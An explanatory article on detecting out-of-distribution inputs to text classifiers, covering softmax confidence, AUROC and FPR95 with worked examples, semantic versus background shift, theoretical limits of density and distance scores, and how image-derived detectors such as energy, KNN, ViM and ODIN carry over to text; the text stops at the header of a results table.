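# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers: what carries over from computer vision and how benchmark leakage distorts the results

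## What counts as out of distribution for a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that gives each piece of text one label from a fixed list. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or customer messages by what the customer wants done. It is trained on labelled examples and tends to work well on texts that resemble them, but in use it also receives other kinds of text and labels those too. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs so that the system can decline, ask again or pass the text to a person. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Most of the later methods came from work on images. *Out-of-Distribution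 Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that established detectors underperform on toxicity filters, sentiment classifiers and reward models, which are classifiers that grade a language model's answers during its training.

### A request with no right label

Suppose an airline runs an assistant for booking flights, and a customer asks it for a meal voucher. (The case comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*.) The assistant's classifier sorts requests by intent, the field's word for what the user wants done, and say it has three intents: book a flight, cancel a flight, change a seat. None of them fits, but the classifier returns one anyway. The reason lies in its last step. The network computes one number per label, a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

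p(y = k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to one across the listed labels, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) produce exactly the same probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the output whether all the logits were low.

A classifier rarely splits its probability evenly across the classes when it receives a strange input. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential in the softmax grows so fast that small changes in the logits change the probabilities a lot. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Text classifiers can make the same mistake. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, describe a phone with no Bluetooth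 module whose owner types "Turn on the Bluetooth please". Many supported commands share the pattern "Turn on … please", which can be enough for the classifier to assign a wrong label confidently.

One way to catch unsupported requests is to add a label called "other". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, using requests that covered 150 intents. Their best classifier labelled 96.9% of the supported requests correctly. It recognised only 40.3% of the unsupported test requests when its training data included 100 unsupported examples, and 59.2% when it included 250. More examples help, but experts have to collect them with care, and no collection covers everything people may type. Using a cut-off on the same classifier's confidence instead of an "other" label caught 52.3% of the unsupported requests.

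A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold to accept or flag the text. Developers usually set the threshold on a validation set, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Larson and colleagues care more about missed OOD requests, because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only prompts the user to rephrase.

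### Where the score comes from

Most classifiers in this literature consist of an encoder and a small layer on top of it. The encoder is a network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, usually BERT, which learned by predicting words missing from sentences, or its relative RoBERTa. It converts each text into an embedding, a vector that represents the text in later computation, and the small layer turns the embedding into logits. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder further, together with that layer, on the labelled ID examples, so the embeddings change too. A detector can use either part. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes scores based on the output probabilities from scores based on internal features, such as the distance between a new text's embedding and those of the training texts.

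The simplest output score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

A low MSP suggests an OOD input. Suppose that "Book me a flight to Oslo" gets logits of (5, 1, 0) for the three intents above. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the MSP is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976. If the voucher request gets (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 11.1, and the MSP is 0.665. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector accepts the first request and flags the second. But if the voucher request had produced (4, 2, 0), which has the same ordering and twice the spread, its MSP would be 0.867 and it would pass as a booking.

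### Two kinds of shift, and how far

"A different distribution" covers a great deal, and Arora and colleagues argue that no one should expect a single detector to catch all of it. They divide a text's features into two groups. Semantic features s are those that bear on the label, such as the words of praise in a review. Background features b, such as the genre of the film, do not. In symbols, with y the label:

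p(s | y) ≠ p(s), while p(b | y) = p(b)

Arora and colleagues also assume that the semantic features s and the background features b are independent, so that p(x) = p(s) · p(b). A semantic shift is a change in s, and it typically comes with a class that was absent from training, such as the intent in the meal voucher example. A background shift is a change in b while the task stays the same. When a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, the positive ones still contain "best" and "beautifully", but "book" has replaced "movie". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts often mix the two, and they classify each case by the kind that dominates.

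Distance matters as well as kind. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data closely and far-OOD inputs plainly do not, but there is no agreed ruler. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, went by human intuition. For a classifier trained on some classes of news headline, they counted headlines from the other classes as near, along with tweets on similar topics. Reviews of films, hotels and restaurants were far, and texts in other languages went into a further group, "distinct". Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, use four steps for intent classifiers:

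- close: unseen intents from the same broad category as the known ones
- mid: unseen intents from other categories of the same dataset
- far: requests from a different dataset
- very far: random letters arranged to look like words

The two scales are not equivalent. For a classifier of home-assistant commands, banking questions are far on the second scale, although both are short requests to a machine. Film reviews and headlines are much further apart. A claim that a method "handles far-OOD text" therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts it handled.

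### Should the classifier refuse, or answer?

No label is correct for the voucher request, so the only good response is to refuse to classify it. The book review is either positive or negative, and a classifier trained on film reviews may well label it correctly. Doing so despite the shift is OOD generalisation, a separate goal from detection. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that models should generalise to OOD examples whenever possible, and detect those that belong to no known class.

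Researchers do not always keep the two apart in practice. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB consists of whole reviews by members of the public. Hendrycks and colleagues train on one and test on the other to measure generalisation, so the ideal classifier labels every input. Arora and colleagues use the same pair to measure detection, which means an ideal detector would flag everything from the second dataset. Their own classifier, trained on SST-2, was right on 92.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with 93.8% of SST-2 sentences, so a perfect detector would have rejected many correct answers. Other background shifts do more harm. The accuracy of a classifier trained on Yelp reviews of businesses fell from 98.2% on Yelp to 88.9% on SST-2, and a warning would have been useful in that case.

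Lang and colleagues define the task as having K classes in the training data and one more in the test data for everything novel. The system must both sort the known classes and put the rest in the extra one. They leave background shift mainly to research on generalisation. Arora and colleagues include both new classes and background shift but exclude inputs meant for a different task altogether, arguing that users usually know what a system is for. Others test on exactly such inputs, so two papers on "OOD detection" can test entirely different kinds of input.

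### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector has given ten texts these MSP scores:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.62 |
| OOD | 0.91, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is here the probability that a randomly chosen ID text has a higher MSP than a randomly chosen OOD text. Five texts in each group make 25 pairs. The top three ID texts score higher than all five OOD texts, which gives 15 correctly ordered pairs. The ID text at 0.88 scores higher than four OOD texts and the one at 0.62 scores higher than two, so 21 of the 25 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 0.84. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Papers often multiply by 100 and report 84.

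AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A deployed detector does need a threshold, and FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. With only five positive texts, reaching 95% requires detecting all five.

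For the same detector and scores, FPR95 depends on which group is treated as positive. If the ID texts are positive, the detector has to accept all of them, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.62. It then also accepts three of the five OOD texts (0.91, 0.75 and 0.66), and FPR95 is 60%. If the OOD texts are positive, the detector has to flag all of them, including the one at 0.91. It then also flags the ID texts at 0.88 and 0.62, and FPR95 is 40%. The first figure is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted, and the second is the share of ID texts wrongly flagged. AUROC is the same either way (0.84 here), as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves the same pairs of ID and OOD texts correctly ranked.

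Papers commonly treat either in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) examples as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, which Lang and colleagues call the usual choice. Arora and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) treat OOD as positive and write FAR95, for false alarm rate.

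Papers also report the false positive rate at different recall levels. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses 95% recall for images but 90% for text, and *PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) also uses 90%. Zheng and colleagues report that one MSP detector on the 150-intent data has a false positive rate of 39.72% at 95% recall and 21.76% at 90%. Comparing the second figure with another paper's FPR95 would make the detector look much better than it is.

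### How researchers build a test

Labelled OOD traffic from real systems is scarce, so most tests reuse datasets that people made for ordinary classification. Six of them recur:

- 20 Newsgroups: about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics, from computer hardware to politics.
- SST-2: almost 70,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about ten words each.
- IMDB: 50,000 full-length film reviews with the same two labels, about 230 words each on average.
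- Yelp: almost 600,000 customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses, again positive or negative.
- News Category: about 210,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2022, in 42 uneven classes.
- CLINC150: the dataset of Larson and colleagues, with 22,500 short requests to an assistant in 150 intents and 1,200 requests that fit none of them.

One way to build a benchmark is to train a classifier on one dataset and treat a second as OOD. If the two share a task, as SST-2, IMDB and Yelp do, the result is mostly a background shift. If the tasks differ, both the text and the labels change. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), for example, tested SST-2 sentiment classifiers on posts from 20 Newsgroups, which differ from film-review sentences in topic and style and have no sentiment label. Such pairs are easy to assemble, but a detector can often tell the datasets apart by cues that have little to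 do with the problem it is meant to solve. IMDB reviews are more than twenty times as long as SST-2 sentences, so a word count alone would separate most of them.

The other construction holds out classes from a single dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and used the remaining five as OOD. This keeps source and style roughly constant and isolates the semantic shift, but the test depends heavily on how the classes are divided. Arora and colleagues trained on the five largest News Category classes and held out 36. Baran and colleagues first merged similar classes into 17, then trained on seven and held out ten, so "News Category with held-out classes" can refer to two different tests. Rawat and colleagues grouped the newsgroups into broad domains, trained on one and tested on others. They dropped a miscellaneous group because they were concerned about leakage, which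 is overlap between data that the evaluation assumes to be separate.

Larson and colleagues object that held-out classes form a few coherent clusters far from the training data, whereas real users make all sorts of unsupported requests in much the same words as supported ones. For CLINC150, they therefore had crowd workers write unsupported requests in the style of supported ones, such as "How are my sports teams doing". Even when workers tried to write requests outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of their requests fell outside them.

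## What theory says a detector can know

A detector built only from in-distribution texts and their labels has no examples of the out-of-distribution texts it must detect. Its performance depends partly on engineering, but some of its limits follow from the mathematics of the score and apply to any dataset and any network.

### Why the background drops out of the confidence

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues use their split of a text x into semantic features s and background features b to predict which detectors will notice which shifts. They start from Bayes' rule for the probability of a label y:

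p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)
= p(b | y) · p(s | y) · p(y)
∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The last step uses the paper's assumption that the background is independent of the label. A factor that is equal for every label cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose a review's wording is four times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, and that positive and negative reviews are equally common. The odds that the review is positive are 4 to 1, so the classifier's confidence is 0.8. If the review is about a subject a million times rarer in the training data, both likelihoods fall by the same factor and the confidence is still 0.8. The density p(x) = p(s) · p(b) includes the background factor p(b), so it falls a millionfold.

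MSP cannot detect a change in the background alone if the classifier is ideal, meaning that it outputs the true p(y | x). More training data or a better network would not help, because the closer a classifier gets to the true p(y | x), the less its output depends on the background.

### Two coordinates, then two hundred

A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let the horizontal coordinate x₁ be the only semantic feature and the vertical coordinate x₂ the only background feature. Positive texts cluster around (1, 0) and negative texts around (−1, 0), in equal numbers. Each cluster is a Gaussian with identity covariance, which means a variance of 1 in both directions and no correlation. Bayes' rule then gives

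p(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x₁))

This is the sigmoid of 2x₁, and x₂ has cancelled. To the right of the vertical axis it is also the MSP.

| Point | Confidence | Density relative to (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.982 | 1 |
| (2, 10) | 0.982 | e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 × 10⁻²² |
| (6, 0) | 0.999994 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.96 |

The point (2, 10) lies ten standard deviations above both clusters. It has the same confidence as (2, 0), but its density is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰.

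The last two rows show that semantic shifts have less consistent effects. A new class at (6, 0) differs from the training data in its semantic feature, but the classifier becomes more confident because the class lies on the far side of the positive cluster. A new class at (0, 0) gets the lowest possible confidence but has the highest density anywhere on the plane, because the two clusters overlap there. Density depends on both kinds of feature, but a shift in either one doesn't necessarily lower it.

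Arora and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind in 200 dimensions. Their two classes have centres at +1 and −1 in every semantic coordinate and at 0 in every background coordinate, again with identity covariance. Because they chose the distributions, they could score each point with the exact p(y | x) and p(x), so training error affected neither detector.

For the semantic shift, they used 40 semantic and 160 background coordinates. They varied r, the share of semantic features common to the ID and OOD data, in steps of 10% and averaged 20 random trials at each step. They describe a larger r as a stronger shift, but their formula defines r as the overlap, so a larger r means a weaker shift. For the background shift, they moved both class centres by the same amount in every background coordinate, and repeated this with different splits of the 200 coordinates between semantic and background.

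Confidence generally outperformed density under semantic shift. Both scores reached a near-perfect AUROC when the two groups shared no semantic features and fell to chance when they shared all of them. Under background shift, detection by confidence did not improve however far the centres moved, because the optimal classifier gives the background coordinates zero weight.

Background noise helps explain why density did worse on semantic shift. The squared distance of an ID point from its class centre averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and 80% of that variance comes from the 160 background coordinates. This noise makes a change in the semantic features harder to detect from density, but it doesn't affect the classifier's score.

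### When the topic gives away the label

The simulation shows what follows from independence. It cannot show that text has this property, because Arora and colleagues built it into the data.

In real data, topics often correlate with labels. Arora and colleagues mention a BERT-based toxicity classifier whose accuracy on the worst-served demographic group was 34.2% below its average, and warn that such a model may flag a comment just because it mentions a group. The group a comment mentions would ordinarily count as background, but it is evidence about the label if the training comments about some groups are more often toxic.

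Suppose a training set mixes book and film reviews, and books make up 80% of the positive reviews but only 20% of the negative ones. Knowing that a review is about a book then multiplies the odds that it is positive by 4, and knowing that it is about a film divides them by 4. If the wording alone gives odds of 4 to 1, the final odds are 16 to 1 for a book review (a confidence of 0.94) and 1 to 1 for a film review (a confidence of 0.5). The topic can therefore raise confidence as easily as lower it, and a rise in confidence is useless for detecting out-of-distribution text.

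The derivation also has a gap. Its middle line splits p(x | y) into separate factors for s and b, which requires the two to be independent among texts with the same label. Arora and colleagues state that b is independent of y and that p(x) = p(s) · p(b), but these conditions do not guarantee that independence. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Even if films and cars received equal shares of praise and the word were equally common in reviews of both, the correct label would still depend on the combination of word and topic.

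In tests on real datasets, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one background shift, from Yelp reviews to SST-2 sentences, where strict independence predicts 0.5. This doesn't prove that topic was the cause, because a single SST-2 sentence contains fewer sentiment words than a full review, so a change of source can also weaken the semantic evidence. The factorisation is best read as predicting which scores should respond to which change. How strongly they respond on a given pair of datasets has to be measured.

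### Likelihood is a poor measure of strangeness

If confidence ignores the background, the natural remedy is to estimate p(x) directly. For text this means a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a text of T tokens is the sum

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Every token adds a negative number to a text's log-likelihood, so long texts have low likelihoods just because they are long. A 230-token film review in which each token has a probability of 1/20 has a log-likelihood of about −689. A bizarre ten-token sentence in which each token has a probability of only 1/1,000 gets about −69, so it looks far more normal. Arora and colleagues found this failure with IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data. The AUROC was close to 0, meaning the detector ranked almost every short sentence as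 more typical than almost every full review.

The usual correction is perplexity, which averages over the tokens before exponentiating:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A text whose tokens all have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 at any length. Arora and colleagues use perplexity as a score, but their printed formula lacks the minus sign, so it gives the inverse of perplexity (0.05 in this example). The printed formula fits their decision rule, which flags a text when its score falls below a threshold. A reader who used standard perplexity with that rule would reverse every ranking.

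Repetition is a second weakness, and averaging does not fix it. Language models assign high probabilities to phrases that have already occurred. If a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 20 and someone appends 20 predictable tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the perplexity of the whole falls to 4.7. One of Arora and colleagues' tests is similar. It uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence. The AUROC of perplexity was 0.196, well below chance. It was even lower, at 0.045, on pairs whose sentences differ by a word and its opposite, and so repeat most of their wording. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

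These are faults of particular estimates of p(x). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that even a perfect density is not the right quantity. Bayes' rule, written as odds, gives

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

A density model fitted to the training data estimates only p(x | ID). A text that is rare in the training data is probably still ID if it is even rarer everywhere else.

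Their example, in which each input is a single number, shows that a better density model can be a worse detector. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The exact ID density gives −2 and +2 the same score, although almost all OOD values are positive, and its AUROC is 0.855. A Gaussian with its mean pushed towards minus infinity is a badly wrong model of the ID data, but it assigns lower density to larger values. That ranking is ideal here and gives an AUROC of 0.921.

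However, the wrong model does well only because it was chosen with knowledge of the shift, which nobody has in advance. If the OOD mean were −2, the wrong model would score 0.079, while the exact density would still score 0.855. The example shows that density is not optimal for any particular shift, but also why people use it when they don't know which shift to expect.

### Distance without direction

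Many detectors avoid modelling the text itself and measure distances between embeddings. A common choice fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to the ID embeddings and scores a new embedding z by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This distance measures each shift relative to the spread of the ID data in that direction. A shift of 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 counts as 1, and a shift of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 10.

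Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a single-author preprint from July concerned mainly with leakage in benchmarks, proves a limit on this score. Suppose the ID and OOD embeddings are both Gaussian with the same covariance, and their means differ by Δ. In d dimensions, the average squared distance of an OOD embedding is

d + Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

When every direction is rescaled to unit variance, the AUROC depends on the length of the shift but not its direction, because the detector has no OOD examples and so cannot learn which direction matters.

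In high dimensions, a detector that doesn't know the direction of the shift can perform much worse than one that does. Suppose every direction has unit variance and the OOD mean lies 3 units from the ID mean. A labelled probe, a simple linear classifier trained on examples of both groups, can learn the direction of the shift and ignore the others. Its best AUROC is 0.983 in any number of dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.947 in two dimensions but only about 0.56 in 768, the usual size of a BERT embedding. In 768 dimensions, the squared distance for ID text averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39, and the shift adds only 9 on average.

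Balachandran reports a similar gap on text, using RoBERTa classifiers trained on 20 Newsgroups without the Mac hardware group. A labelled probe separated the missing group from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91. The better of two unsupervised scores, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest training texts, reached only 0.57. The embeddings contained the difference, but a detector fitted on ID data alone had no way to identify it.

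The proof does not cover every distance-based detector. Balachandran proves the result only for Gaussians with a shared covariance, but asserts that it extends to nearest-neighbour distance. Fine-tuned embeddings usually form one cluster per class, and detectors that measure the distance to the closest class centre respond to direction. In the two-class example above, moving a typical positive text two units left puts it on the negative centre, while moving it two units up takes it away from both centres. The only directional information these detectors use is the location of the known classes.

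Changing how the directions are weighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Balachandran compared Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance on a 77-number summary of how each text's embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. For a classifier trained on SST-2, switching to Euclidean distance raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.908 with 20 Newsgroups as OOD, but lowered it from 0.838 to 0.808 with MNLI. On images, Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis detection by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful feature directions. However, they needed OOD data to find those directions, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection of others worse.

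### What the ID labels leave out

A probe can succeed only if the embedding still contains the difference, and fine-tuning does not specifically reward keeping it. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, so the dog and cat embeddings overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. An airline's intent classifier could fail in the same way. To tell booking from cancelling, it needs to represent what the customer wants done to a flight, but it can discard whether the request concerns a flight or a meal voucher.

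Li and colleagues conclude that such detectors are misspecified. Feature-based scores measure whether an embedding is unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the choice among the known labels is difficult. Neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution. "Cancel my flight to Oslo and change my seat on the way back" is an ordinary request, but it will probably get a low MSP because it belongs to two of the airline's intents. When they tested how well confidence-based scores separate ID photographs that fit several labels from photographs of unseen classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

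Their evidence on text is much thinner. It consists of one classifier, a network called BART trained on MNLI, and two OOD datasets. One is SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, and the other is QNLI, which someone adapted from questions about Wikipedia. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ID pairs, four confidence-based scores wrongly accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI, which is what a random score would do. For QNLI the figures were 82.6% to 88.4%. (The main text of the paper claims more than 92% for QNLI, but its own table has the lower numbers.)

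SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so the difference between them is largely a background shift. A classifier that can still do its task on image captions should stay confident, as the factorisation predicts, and accepting the captions may be the right decision. The result supports the claim that confidence does not measure where a text came from, but it provides little evidence about whether confidence can detect requests that have no correct label.

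A popular reply is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for instance by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate and vanishes in the limit, even though OOD inputs still exist. When they trained a single linear layer on fixed image features, detection did get worse with more data. The argument is less decisive for a fully trained text encoder than for one linear layer, because several large networks can agree on all the ID data and still differ elsewhere.

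Pretraining weakens the argument further, because the encoder may retain distinctions it learned in pretraining that the ID labels never required. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps on images, but their largest model still had an error of over 5% that they attribute to indistinguishable features. They estimated this error with a linear probe, and a more flexible probe might have given a lower estimate.

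### Guarantees need assumptions about the unknown

All of these arguments concern particular scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 paper, ask whether any algorithm could do better. The algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled ID examples and returns a rule for classifying or rejecting inputs. Let D be one combination of an ID and an OOD distribution, and R_D(h) the average loss of a rule h on the resulting mixture. OOD detection is learnable over a collection of such combinations if a single algorithm satisfies, for every D in it,

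E[ R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

The rule need not be perfect. It only has to approach the best rule available for each combination.

If the collection includes every possible combination of supported and unsupported requests, no algorithm can learn the best rule in every case from any non-trivial set of rules. Imagine two companies whose assistants receive identical supported requests, a few of which read "Can you help me?". At one company, unsupported requests almost never read this way, so the best rule accepts the message. At the other, most unsupported requests do, so the best rule flags it. Because both companies have the same training data, any algorithm gives them the same rule, which is wrong for at least one of them.

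Fang and colleagues prove that even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, learning remains impossible under mild conditions if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of the set's flexibility, and in ordinary classification a finite value normally guarantees that learning succeeds. For rules that fully connected networks can express, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts within BERT's 512-token limit meet this condition, but with a vocabulary of about 30,000 there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the finiteness is no practical help.

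Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. The main one is that, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, respond that the picture is less bleak if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. They still find that a lack of overlap is insufficient on its own, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, but modest extra assumptions change the answer:

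| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may vary by case | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and smooth ID or OOD densities | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region with a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

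Their general method rejects any input that could be OOD in some scenario consistent with the training sample. When the assumption is a gap of τ, the method accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. This is a nearest-neighbour detector, and with enough data it works whichever direction the OOD inputs lie in.

Whether text has such a gap depends on the encoder. Training can close a gap that any person would see, as it did when the dogs landed among the cats. Unsupported requests written in the style of supported ones are a hard case from the start. ID examples alone cannot show whether the gap exists, because it depends partly on the OOD texts.

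These theorems also describe worst cases. They rule out a guarantee over a whole class of situations, but they do not predict the AUROC for a particular newsgroup or set of customer requests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. If so, a good benchmark score is partly due to the benchmark.

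## Comparison studies of image detectors applied to text

Most detectors that researchers now run on text were designed for image classifiers, and systematic comparisons on text came late. By 2022 image researchers had a shared benchmark with 13 methods. A year later, Baran and colleagues found that papers on text still compared new methods with only a few existing ones.

Part of the gap comes from the lack of an agreed definition of OOD, since a detector that passes a test with new classes may fail one with a new background. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, found no consensus on a benchmark and borrowed one from earlier work. They also note that image researchers can deform a photograph slightly and measure how the network responds, but text consists of tokens, which cannot change by a small amount. Lang and colleagues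 add that many language systems output whole sequences instead of one label, and that a message in a dialogue may only make sense together with the messages before it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both images and text in the paper that introduced it, so both fields had the same baseline from the beginning. But most later detectors were built for image networks and tested on them.

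### Scores from the last layer

Let f₁, …, f_K be the logits of a classifier with K labels, and h the embedding from which it computes them. The energy score is

E(x) = T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. (Some papers put a minus sign in front. In this form, ID texts should score higher.) The logits (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10), which have the same MSP, have energies of 2.41 and −7.59. With T = 1, energy equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the MSP, so it depends on how large the top logit is as well as how far it leads the others.

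ReAct replaces every number in the embedding h above a cut-off c with c, then recomputes the logits and uses their energy as the score. The reasoning is that OOD inputs can produce a few very large activations, which cause false confidence.

DICE changes the weights instead. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. DICE calculates how much each weight contributes on average over the ID data, keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. It then scores each input by the energy of the new logits.

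KL-Matching compares all the probabilities with a set of templates. For each label c, it averages the probability vectors of the ID texts that the classifier assigns to c, which gives a template d_c. The score is the divergence from the closest template:

KLM(x) = min_c Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / d_c,ₖ)

A large value suggests an OOD input.

GradNorm measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if a developer began training the classifier to spread its probability evenly on this input. For a single linear layer, the size of that gradient works out as

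G(x) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|)

The first factor is the size of the embedding, and the second is how uneven the probabilities are. In-distribution inputs are supposed to have larger values.

### Scores from the embedding

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest training embedding, h₍ₖ₎, usually after rescaling both to length 1:

D_k(h) = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖ ‖

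A cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two embeddings gives a distance of 0.45, and a similarity of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the ID data, but it has to store the training embeddings and search them for every new text.

For classifiers, Mahalanobis distance usually has one mean μ_c per label and a covariance matrix Σ that all labels share:

D²(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

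Colombo and colleagues use the distance to the mean of the predicted label instead of the minimum, because it did slightly better in their tests.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the embedding with the logits. It finds the main directions in which the training embeddings vary and takes the part r of the new embedding that lies outside them. If the training embeddings lay almost entirely along a horizontal line through the origin, a new one at (3, 4) would have a residual of length 4. ViM multiplies this length by a constant α, which brings it to the typical size of a top logit, and subtracts the energy:

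ViM(x) = α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

A text looks OOD if its embedding points in an unusual direction, if its logits are low, or both.

### A small change to the input

ODIN, the detector of Liang, Li and Srikant, is the clearest case of a tool made for pixels. It first divides the logits by a large temperature. It then computes how the log-probability of the top label would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

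x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

ODIN runs the classifier again on the perturbed input x′ and uses the new MSP as its score. The perturbation tends to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores.

A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121 and the photograph still looks the same. A token is an entry in a vocabulary list, and adding a small number to its position gives either an unrelated token or none at all. A developer can still compute the gradient for the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network and shift those, but the shifted vectors no longer correspond to any text, and a value of ε chosen for pixels would have no meaning for them. ODIN's temperature carries over without difficulty, and Lang and colleagues describe the method only in terms of it.

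### Eight detectors on RoBERTa

Baran and colleagues tested MSP and the seven other scores above, but not ODIN or Mahalanobis distance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of seven training sets with five random seeds, giving 35 classifiers. All eight scores work on a classifier that has already been trained, so the researchers could apply every score to the same networks.

The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. Each of the two middle columns is an average over six pairs of datasets. For the newsgroups, Baran and colleagues trained on one of three domains (computers, politics or sports) and used each of the other two as OOD data. For the reviews, they did the same with IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp.

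| Detector | Held-out news classes | Tweets | New newsgroup domain | New source of reviews | Random ID words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
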